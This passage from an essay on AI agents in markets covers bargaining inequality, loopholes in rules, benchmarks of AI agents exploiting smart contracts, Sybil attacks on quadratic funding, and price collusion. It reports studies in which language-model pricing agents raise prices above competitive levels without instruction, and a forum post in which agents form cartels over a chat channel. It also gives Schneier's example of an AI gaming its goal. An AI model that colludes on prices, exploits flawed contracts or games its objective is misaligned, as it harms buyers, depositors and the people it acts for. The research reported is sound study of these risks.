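Both sides can accept the result of Project Deal. Suppose that, without AI, a skilled negotiator gets $2,600 of the $4,000 at stake in the Toyota sale and an unskilled one gets $1,400. If both used the same cheap agent, they might get $2,000 each. If the skilled negotiator then bought a better agent, the split might become $2,300 to $1,700. Agent quality would matter, just as Anthropic found, but the gap between the two negotiators would be half what it was without AI. The disadvantage might also shift from people who are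 bad at haggling to people who cannot afford a good agent.

To tell whether agents narrow the gap overall, researchers have to compare them with people who bargain for themselves. The Booth study made this comparison, which Project Deal did not, and found no narrowing, so it is the best evidence against the optimistic view. But it covered only one kind of sale, with instructions that people wrote from scratch. Bronevetsky's summary of the talk suggests that differences between users may shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because an agent would then depend less on how its owner words a request. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), however, argues that better general capabilities in the models will not be enough to ensure fair outcomes.

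A field trial could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would measure people's income and bargaining skill, then randomly assign them to bargain for themselves, use the same cheap agent, or choose and pay for their own. If the optimists are right, results should depend less on income and skill in the second and third groups than in the first. If people in the third group who pay for better agents do much better than the others, the worry about agentic inequality is justified. The trial would have to count failed negotiations as well as completed deals. It should also include companies on the other side, because a shop that upgrades its own agent could take back whatever its customers had gained. Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether the advantage of having the best agent is levelling off.

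### Losses that the loser cannot see

People usually deal with a bad service by complaining or going elsewhere, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in 1970. Both depend on the customer knowing that something is wrong.

An owner will notice some failures by an agent, such as spending more than they have. One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A poor price is much harder to spot. If the owner of the folding bike had been willing to accept $30, a sale at $38 would have looked like a success. Anthropic knew the bike could have sold for $65 only because it had run the market more than once.

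Experience would not help most people much either. If the prices of comparable goods have a standard deviation of $10, a seller would need about 220 sales with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.68 difference between them at the usual statistical threshold. In Project Deal's real market, the average participant made between five and six deals. A company that makes thousands of sales a week could easily run the comparison and switch to the better agent, the same advantage that Galanter's repeat players have over one-shotters. The side more likely to have a strong agent is therefore also better able to judge its agent's quality.

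If customers cannot judge agents by their results, developers have less reason to make them bargain better and may find it more profitable to make them cheaper or more pleasant. People also do not always choose the help that earns them most. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining in groups, participants preferred an AI that advised them, although groups earned more when the AI negotiated for them. Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind* argues that people who delegate may understand less about why their agents acted as they did, even when the results improve, which makes it harder to know when to step in.

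Someone who does discover a loss may have no grounds for complaint. Nobody in Project Deal broke a rule, and an agent that sells a bike for more than its owner's minimum has done what its owner asked. To make a claim under product liability law, the customer would have to argue that an agent is defective because a better one exists. Sharp and colleagues note that responsibility is hard to assign under that law when a better agent simply outcompetes another.

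The people who run the market may not see a problem either. Boston's school officials could look at the share of pupils who got their first choice and conclude that the old system was working well. Fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 would similarly reassure a marketplace's operators. They could instead compare prices for similar goods by the model each side used, but only if they recorded the models and had a reason to look. Giving everyone an equally good agent would remove this particular gap without anyone having to detect it.

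Developers could also train strong agents to hold back. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they represent a client without crushing the other side. A person with a weak agent would benefit from such restraint but would find it as hard to verify as the loss it is meant to prevent.

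## Exploits: moves that the rules allow and the designers did not intend

The agents in Project Deal used the market as intended, to buy and sell. A capable participant can also look for exploits, which are moves that follow the rules as written but defeat their purpose. Forging a signature breaks the rules, so it is not an exploit. Neither is outbidding everyone at an auction, even if it upsets the losers, because the auction exists to let the highest bidder win.

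A neutral rule cannot separate exploits from ordinary use, because the designer's purpose is not part of the rule. Under equal treatment, two people who send the same message in the same circumstances get the same outcome, even if one is using the rule as its designer hoped and the other is defeating that purpose. The designer can forbid the message, but only for both of them.

### Tax avoidance

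From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows. Richer people tended to have more windows, and an inspector could count them from the street. Some owners bricked up windows to pay less. The rule allowed this, but it defeated the aim of making richer people pay more, so it was an exploit. An owner who bricked up a window to keep out the cold paid the same reduced tax, and an inspector who only counted windows could not tell the two owners apart.

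The definition is harder to apply when people dispute a rule's purpose. Someone who pays into a pension to reduce their tax bill is doing what the legislature wanted. It is less clear whether a company that moves its patents to a low-tax country is exploiting the rules, because the hundreds of legislators who voted for those rules had different aims. People who agree on the wording of a tax law can therefore still disagree about whether a scheme is an exploit.

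Courts sometimes require an action to serve a rule's purpose as well as match its wording. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take some shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it as part of a "reorganization", and dissolved it a few days later. Her steps matched the wording of the tax statute, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the reorganization had no business purpose. Judges who reason this way can stop exploits that nobody foresaw, but taxpayers then cannot work out what they owe from the text alone and have to trust judges to identify its purpose fairly.

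### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Customers could borrow against their holdings, up to a limit the code calculated from market prices. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took a large position in Mango's own token, MNGO, and pushed up its price by buying it on other exchanges. Mango's code valued his position at the new price and let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' deposits as a loan. He later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

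A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports. The commodities convictions failed because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors tried to tie the case to New York through a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who could not withdraw money. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the crime.

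Wire fraud also requires a false statement, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, so it had not told customers that they had to repay what they borrowed. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, in a passage quoted by DL News. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the code measured its value without relying on his word. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence and read the law too narrowly.

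So the trade fits the definition of an exploit of Mango's code, but that does not make it legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not extend the "code allowed it" argument to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms. A move is an exploit only relative to a particular set of rules. A purchase can comply with an exchange's code and still break a country's commodities law, and the ruling did not settle whether Eisenberg's purchases broke commodities law.

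A second American case ended similarly in November 2026. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of using a software bug to take $25 million in 12 seconds from people who used bots to trade on Ethereum. After a jury could not agree on a verdict, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because they had made no false statements and were not trading on a regulated market whose rules prohibited what they did, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She added that the court was not deciding whether their conduct was right or moral. In both cases the designers had written down little besides the code, so prosecutors had little else they could use to show that the defendants had deceived anyone.

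### Schneier's argument

The security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI to make exploits far more common. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay he wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2021, he argues that people can hack tax codes, financial markets and legal systems much as they hack computers. His argument has four premises:

- Complicated rules contain moves that their designers did not foresee.
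- Finding these moves takes a lot of skilled search.
- AI makes the search cheap.
- Whoever finds such a move can profit from it before anyone repairs the rules.

Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, concludes that AI will exploit social and economic systems at an unprecedented "speed, scale, and scope". Some people will ask an AI to look for loopholes. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, he worries more about an AI that finds them without being asked. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose programmer wanted it to stop bumping into things and trained it to avoid triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to reduce their tax bill might get a scheme they would have rejected if they had understood it.

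Complicated rules often contain unforeseen moves, but it is hard to say exactly how often. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that under nearly every voting rule for three or more candidates, voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents examine 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two they could exploit, or roughly one in 1,400, though they may have missed others.

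There is good evidence that the effort needed to find flaws has protected people. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) observes that human attackers either put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, or look for a flaw shared by millions of devices. They mostly ignore programs with a few hundred users, which are often badly protected, because the reward would not justify the work. Even flaws in public code can go unused for some time. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) examined the flaws behind 18 past attacks and found that half had been open for more than 24 days before the attack. Some attackers may have been waiting for more money to arrive, but in many cases probably nobody had looked hard enough.

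### How well AI agents find exploits

Smart contracts also make it possible to measure how cheap it has become to search for exploits, because researchers can run an attack on a private copy of a blockchain and count the money taken. Gervais and Zhou did this with six models in mid-2025, and Xiao and colleagues followed with ten. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a test built with the investment firm Paradigm from flaws that human auditors had found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated Anthropic's test in May, and *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger one in June.

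| Study | Targets | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Zhou | 27 past attacks | 63% reproduced by six models together |
| Xiao and colleagues | 405 contracts attacked in 2020–2025 | 51% exploited by ten models together |
| OpenAI | 117 flaws found by auditors | 71% score for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 attacks reported in 2026 | All 12 reproduced by Claude Mythos Preview |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 past attacks | GPT-5.5 took 44% of the original profit on average |

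The scores are hard to compare because Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per contract, while Huang and colleagues gave only partial credit to an agent that took less than the original attacker. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, objected that at least four of the flaws EVMbench labels high severity are not exploitable in practice. The objection is fair, but four flaws out of more than a hundred make little difference to the result.

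The trend is clearer. On EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released just over six months before it published the test. Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The share that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56% in a year. Cheng and colleagues estimate that, for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, total simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months. This last figure is shaky because a few rich contracts dominate the totals, but none of the tests suggests a plateau, and stronger models have come out since.

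Search is also cheap. Huang and colleagues report a cost of $2.39 per case for GPT-5.5, but these tests use contracts already known to be flawed, and a real attacker also has to pay to search the sound ones. The 2,849 live contracts are therefore better evidence on cost. GPT-5 took $1.22 on average to examine each one, or $3,476 in total, and the two flaws were worth $3,694, a profit of only $109 per flaw. However, Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same money as six months earlier.

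There is much less evidence about tax law. In the 2010s, Erik Hemberg and colleagues at MIT built a program in which tax schemes and audit policies evolved in response to each other. When they tried it on a known partnership scheme, the two sides moved in cycles, with different schemes spreading as the auditors changed what they looked for. In 2022 the tax scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and two computer scientists proposed a tool called Shelter Check, which would look for new schemes before taxpayers used them. Neither project measured how many working loopholes a current model can find. That would be difficult to test, because a tax scheme might not fail until a court hears the case years later, whereas a smart contract pays out at once if an exploit works. AI agents have improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, so their results on smart contracts may not carry over to tax.

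### Who profits before the repair

The same delay weakens Schneier's last premise for tax. Gregory used her scheme in 1928 and lost in court in 1935, so her gain was provisional. On a blockchain, payments are final within minutes, and the finder of a flaw usually keeps the money unless they choose to return it.

Gervais and Zhou compared the incentives of attackers and defenders there. Suppose that a scan costs c, that a share ρ of contracts have a flaw, and that an exploit is worth V. An attacker and a defender use the same AI, so each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. The attacker takes everything, while the defender reports the flaw for a reward, or bounty, worth a share b of V. Their expected gains per scan are:

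Attacker: ρV/2 − c

Defender: ρbV/2 − c

If each scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed, and the bounty is 10% of the exploit's value, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. An attacker who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns the bounty on the same exploit can pay for about 3,300.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed bounty. It applies to outsiders looking for flaws in other people's contracts, not to an owner who would lose the full amount. An owner who scans a contract before releasing it also doesn't have to win a race. At the same cost and odds, the scan is worthwhile if the contract will hold more than $3,000, provided the scan reliably catches the flaw. Owners therefore have a stronger incentive to search than attackers do.

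Many contracts have no attentive owner. When Xiao and colleagues tried to report the two flaws the AI had found, one developer did not reply and they could not find a way to contact the other. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from one contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the AI found the flaw in the other contract, an attacker found it too and took about $1,000.

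### Rules that people can trust are hard to repair

Buterin advised designers who want credible neutrality to publish their code and rarely change it. Both practices make exploits more dangerous, because anyone can search public code for flaws and developers can't quickly repair code that is designed not to change. Of the 541 attacked contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 had a design that allowed upgrades, so any flaw in the other 388 was permanent.

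A contract that someone can upgrade has a different weakness, because whoever can replace the code to fix a flaw can also replace it with code that takes everyone's deposits. A common compromise is to announce each upgrade several days in advance, so that users who dislike it can leave. But attackers can also use the announcement to find the flaw before the fix takes effect. This matters more now that AI can work backwards from a fix to an attack. In one test that Cheng and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview received flawed versions of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fixes, and turned 21 of the 41 flaws into attacks that could run any code within the engine.

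Ethereum's users faced this conflict in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The following month, most of the network adopted a special change to the blockchain that moved the money back, but this wrote a specific outcome into a system that was supposed to be neutral. A minority refused and kept running the unchanged version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

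Keeping the code secret is a weak solution. Of the 541 attacked contracts, 116 (21%) had no published readable source code. Xiao and colleagues expect secrecy to protect less as agents get better at reconstructing how a program works. Secrecy also prevents users from checking the rules for themselves.

### How far the defences reach

The most obvious reply to Schneier, which he makes himself, is that designers can use the same AI to search their rules before attackers do. In the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021), he suggests testing new tax laws for loopholes, so that legislators at least have to debate the loopholes. This reply is strong for new rules, because before release nobody's money is at stake and the designer can change anything without losing users' trust.

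It is weaker for rules already in use, because a repair has to stop the exploit without stopping ordinary use, which agents find difficult. When Huang and colleagues asked them to fix flawed contracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the original attacks, but mostly by breaking the contract, and all the legitimate transactions still worked in only 1.1% of cases. GPT-5.5 blocked fewer attacks but made a proper repair in 23.4% of cases. On an earlier version of EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI adds that agents looking for flaws sometimes stop after finding one. This is a problem mainly for defenders, who need to find every flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one.

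Testing before release also protects only against searchers about as good as the tester. A contract that nobody can change has to withstand every later model, and a flaw that GPT-5 missed might be easy for its successors to find. Old laws have a similar problem. Schneier worries most about the transition period, when capable AIs start searching rules that people wrote without AI, because no government is set up to deal with hundreds of new loopholes at once.

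Formal verification avoids the problem of stronger searchers. Programmers write a specification, an exact description of what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. The proof holds however capable the attacker is, much like a dominant-strategy guarantee. But it covers only what the specification states. Suppose someone had proved that Mango's code never lent more than a fixed share of the market value of a customer's holdings. That could have remained true throughout Eisenberg's trade, and the proof would not have revealed the mistake, which was to rely on a price that one trader could move.

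Still, verification could prevent many exploits. Huang and colleagues attribute 23% of their cases to price manipulation, and the rest to errors in accounting, access control, input checks and the order in which a contract completes its steps. For those other errors, programmers can often specify the correct behaviour exactly. AI should also make proofs easier to write. But someone has to decide whether the specification captures what people want, and a tax code usually has no specification apart from the law itself.

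Very simple rules leave fewer possible exploits to search through, and for some rules, such as a second-price auction of a single item, simplicity is enough. But it does not help when a rule measures something other than what its designer cares about. The window tax was easy to understand, and homeowners could exploit it by bricking up their windows. Buterin's five-flag rule is just as simple, but it counts accounts instead of the number of people who object.

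## One actor as many participants: false identities, copies and collusion

Many mechanisms, even strategy-proof ones, share the five-flag rule's assumption that each account belongs to a separate person who decides independently. The guarantee of strategy-proofness covers each participant's choice of a single message, but not two messages from one person or messages that several people choose together. Software makes it easier to send multiple messages and to coordinate them. An owner can copy a program a thousand times, give each copy an account and have them all work towards one goal, and a neutral rule will treat them as a thousand participants.

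### Bidding under two names

In the earlier example, a market rents out two stalls by the VCG mechanism. Ann would pay 10 for both stalls and has no use for one alone. Dan would pay 4 for each, or 8 for both. If they bid honestly, Ann wins both stalls and pays 8, which is what Dan loses because she takes part.

Suppose Dan registers as two bidders, one offering 9 for the left stall and the other 9 for the right. Together these bids beat Ann's. The first name pays 1, because the other bidders would get stalls worth 10 without it and get 9 with it. The second name pays 1 for the same reason. Dan gets both stalls for 2, the market's income falls from 8 to 2, and Ann loses even though she values the stalls more than Dan does. If Dan had bid 10 under each name, he would have paid nothing. His main risk is misjudging how much Ann would pay. If she would pay 17, his two bids of 9 still win, but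 they cost him 16.

The problem extends beyond VCG. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy even for someone who has several names. They proved that when people can bid on combinations of items, no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to those who value them most.

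1. Ben would pay 9 for the left stall and Cara 9 for the right, so they must beat Ann. Ben would still win if he claimed to value his stall at just over 1. The auction therefore can't charge him more than about 1, or he would understate his value. The same is true of Cara.
2. Eve would pay 9 for each stall, and Ann is her only rival. She could pose as Ben and Cara and win both stalls for about 2, so the auction can't charge her more than that under her own name.
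3. Dan should lose to Ann, because 8 is less than 10. But he can claim to have Eve's values and win both stalls for about 2, so honesty is not his best choice.

A designer can protect against false names by giving up some efficiency. For example, the market could rent out the two stalls as a single lot in a second-price auction, where a bidder's extra names can only raise the price. But Ann would then win with her bid of 10 even if Ben and Cara valued the separate stalls at 8 and 7.

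Yokoo and colleagues also found that VCG itself is safe when each extra bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. This condition holds when the items are identical and nobody values an additional one more than the last. It fails for the stalls, because neither Ben nor Cara alone adds anything to the total when Ann is also bidding, but together they raise it from 10 to 15.

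### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) as a way to support projects that help many people a little. Donors give to projects they like, and a sponsor adds matching money. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A single gift of 100 earns no match, so the project receives 100. If 100 people give 1 each, the project receives 100², or 10,000, of which 9,900 is matching money. The rule deliberately rewards wide support because it is evidence of wide benefit. But one donor with 100 accounts can get the same match. In general, splitting a gift of c equally among n accounts raises the funding from c to nc. Real sponsors have limited budgets, so most of the extra money would otherwise have gone to other projects.

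Separate people can also exploit the formula by working together. Suppose two project owners have 100 each to give. If each gives it all to their own project, neither earns a match. If each gives 50 to both projects, each project receives 200. If only one owner splits their money, that owner's project receives 50 and the other's receives about 291. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which should discourage such deals in a single round, but *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that owners can sustain them when rounds repeat indefinitely. A person with two accounts doesn't face this dilemma, because they don't have to trust anyone else.

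Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding to support open-source software, publishes figures on suspected false accounts. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, reports that Gitcoin flagged 27.9% of users in round 12. In round 14, it flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors (36%), who had made 27% of the contributions. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, excluding them avoided a "fraud tax" of $879,000. The number of flags probably overstates the problem, since the process flagged more accounts than human reviewers would have. Many of the flagged accounts also seemed to be run by people who wanted future airdrops rather than matching money. In an airdrop, a blockchain project gives free tokens to early users, and these people hoped to qualify by building up a record of activity.

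Airdrops attract false accounts on a larger scale. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the addresses in some notable airdrops were false. In *Airdrops* (2023), Messias, Yaish and Livshits describe one person who used over 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to qualify for tokens from the ZKsync network. They also found that, in nine major airdrops, recipients sold up to 66% of the tokens in their first transfer. Quick sales are weaker evidence of false accounts, since real users may also prefer cash.

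Another project, LayerZero, offered to let people who reported their own false accounts keep 15% of those accounts' tokens. If accounts that are caught get nothing, this offer appeals only to people who think their chance of being caught is above 85%. Detection methods typically look for accounts that behave alike or send each other money, so software that gives each account its own plausible history could lower the chance of being caught.

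### Counting money or counting people

The simplest defence is to make splitting an account pointless. Suppose a rule gives f(w) votes to an account holding w tokens. If f(x) + f(y) is greater than f(x + y), a holder gains by splitting an account in two. If the sum is smaller, separate holders gain by pooling their tokens. Only a rule that gives votes in proportion to tokens avoids both, so someone with a thousand times the tokens gets a thousand times the votes.

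Quadratic voting tries to limit the power of wealth by giving √w votes to an account with w tokens. A holder of 10,000 tokens then gets 100 times as many votes as someone with one token, instead of 10,000 times as many. Holders can get around this limit by splitting their tokens among many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that fees for opening and using accounts are not enough to deter splitting, as some designers had hoped they would be. If each account costs c tokens in fees, the best plan is to put c tokens in each one, which yields 1/(2√c) votes per token, counting the fees. With a fee of 0.01 tokens, the holder of 10,000 tokens can fill 500,000 accounts and cast 50,000 votes. Someone with twice as many tokens can cast twice as many votes, so power is again proportional to wealth among people who split their tokens, while honest people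 with one account each fall far behind. Higher fees reduce the number of votes per token, but votes remain proportional to wealth.

Bennett and colleagues applied their model to 50 past votes in five blockchain organisations. For the exchange Uniswap, matching all the votes cast would have taken an average of $302.6 million in tokens under its actual rule of one vote per token. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens among many accounts could have done it with $74,900. These figures are calculated rather than drawn from observed attacks. Opponents who noticed an attack might turn out in larger numbers, but it would take a very large number of them to close a gap of that size.

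The alternative is to count people, which requires proof that each account belongs to a different person. A personhood credential is a digital token meant to provide this proof, ideally without revealing who the person is. Worldcoin issues credentials after a biometric scan, and BrightID relies on people's social connections. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), Gitcoin's Passport asks users to link social media accounts and pay some tokens.

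Bennett and colleagues identify three competing aims for these systems: protecting privacy, including everyone and resisting fraud. A stricter check stops more false accounts, but it collects more sensitive information and excludes people who can't or won't provide it. A rule that excludes them is still formally neutral, but it will seem less neutral to people who lack the required documents.

Even with a perfect check at enrolment, people could still rent out their credentials. A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but someone else may be using it now. In the quadratic funding example, a donor with 100 to give earns another 100 in matching money for each identity they add, so they could pay almost that much to rent one and still gain. A person who never planned to take part might accept far less. Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes in ordinary elections because the buyer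 can't check how the seller voted, but they don't help when the buyer holds the seller's credential and casts the vote. Repeating the biometric scan at every use would make renting harder, but it would also cost more and intrude further on privacy.

For these reasons, Bennett and colleagues consider proof of personhood necessary but insufficient when a vote controls a lot of money. They suggest requiring a proposal to pass two separate votes under different rules, or to win support from a minimum number of verified people as well as enough tokens.

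Even if nobody rented out a credential, verified people might not decide independently. If a million people let copies of the same assistant vote for them, each vote would belong to a real person, but one bias in the assistant could affect every vote.

### Why truthful auctions are weak against coalitions

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 60, 50 and 20. The first wins and pays 50. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays only 20, and the two can share the 30 saved. The same rule that makes honest bidding safe for individuals also makes this agreement easy to keep. Because winners don't pay their own bids, the first bidder can still bid 60, and the second could win only by paying 60 for something worth 50 to them. In a first-price auction, the first bidder has to lower their bid to just over 20 to benefit, and the second can then break the agreement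 and win by bidding a little more.

Coalitions can do even better when there are several items. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two bidders prefer different items. Each values their preferred item at 10, the other at 9 and the pair at 18. Under VCG, if both bid honestly, each wins their preferred item and pays 8. If each pretends to want only that item, both pay nothing, and each gains 10 instead of 2. False names would not help either bidder here, so an auction can be safe against false names and still be vulnerable to collusion.

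### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers, in which each earns 0.08 per period at competitive prices and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price. A seller who undercuts the other three can earn 0.34, which is 0.14 more. But if the others respond by competing, that seller then earns 0.12 less per period than it did at the monopoly price, so two periods of punishment are enough to make the price cut unprofitable.

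Pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs responded to price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones. There is some evidence of similar effects in real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

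Those programs needed long training, which language models do not. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, and ran this 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to maximize long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They were lower when the instructions included a hint that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and without that hint the agents' profits came close to a monopolist's. An agent set higher prices when the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into its notes. They found similar results with GPT-5.2.

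Real competitors differ from each other more than these agents did. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied sellers running on the open model DeepSeek-R1, making them patient or short-sighted by changing how far ahead their instructions told them to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
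| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information helped buyers, and so did having five sellers. A difference in model size barely helped, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Unequal capability between sellers therefore does not reliably protect buyers.

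How a firm uses its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that received only summaries, and occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this effect.

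Lee's experiment is the most direct test of mixed markets. It used the cheapest models from four developers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion overall, although collusion nearly vanished when each seller used a different model. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini agents were the most collusive, at 92%. Gemini tended to set the highest price and earned less than its Claude or DeepSeek partners, which charged slightly less and took more of the sales. The seller that pushes prices up may not be the one that profits most, which makes it harder to decide whom to hold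 responsible.

Competition law generally requires an agreement for collusion to be illegal, and these agents made none. Agents that can communicate may make one. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes simulated traders that used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices without being told to.

### Do copies coordinate more easily?

Two copies of a model might cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both are sure to make the same choice, they do better by cooperating than by defecting. Their similarity is a problem when they need to choose differently, as when two robots must take different routes.

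*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 13 models in one-off games, telling each agent only that its counterparts ran the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible joint result in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna also usually beat the equilibrium benchmark. Several smaller models did well when the players had to make the same choice but came close to the worst possible result when they had to make different choices. Coordination was much weaker in teams, though the two strongest models were not tested in team games. The study did not pair different models, so it can't show how much of the success came from the agents being copies.

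*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, with 276 pairings of 23 open models. Pairs with more similar internal representations of text cooperated better, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size and performance. In a game where one model guesses a secret word from the other's hint, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. However, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that two instances of the same model often failed to settle on the same convention, even in simple games.

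The evidence on prices is less worrying. Lee cites a 2026 experiment in which pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than pairs from different developers. But each agent worked for a separate firm, so even identical copies had a reason to undercut each other. Copies that work for the same owner have no such reason. The owner can tell four apparently competing sellers to charge the monopoly price from the first day, so they don't need to guess what the others will do.

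## How equal reward rules produce concentrated shares

Bitcoin miners can't win more block rewards by using false names. They race to solve a puzzle by guessing, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. But even a modest cost advantage can bring a miner a large share of the rewards.

### A prize split in proportion to investment

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, calculated the size of that share. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, regardless of their total computing power. They therefore compete for a fixed prize, and each expects a share equal to its share of the computing power.

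Suppose the prize is worth 1. Miner i buys qᵢ units of computing power at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and all the miners together buy Q. Miner i's share is xᵢ = qᵢ/Q, and its profit is xᵢ − cᵢqᵢ. Buying one more unit raises its share by about (1 − xᵢ)/Q. The 1 − xᵢ appears because a new machine also competes with the miner's own older machines, so a miner that already had the whole prize would gain nothing by expanding. Each miner keeps buying until the gain from another unit equals its cost:

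(1 − xᵢ)/Q = cᵢ

If c* stands for 1/Q, this becomes:

xᵢ = 1 − cᵢ/c*

A miner's share is 1 minus the ratio of its cost to a threshold cost, c*. Miners whose costs are at or above the threshold buy nothing. Since the shares must add up to 1, the threshold is the sum of the active miners' costs divided by one less than their number.

The same formula gives miner i's spending, cᵢqᵢ, as xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), so the miner's profit is xᵢ − xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = xᵢ². A miner with twice another's share therefore makes four times the profit.

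In this example, ten of eleven miners pay 1 per unit of computing power. The table shows what happens as the eleventh miner's cost falls, with profits as a percentage of the prize.

| Eleventh miner's cost | Threshold | Its share | Share of each other miner | Its profit | Profit of each other miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 25.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
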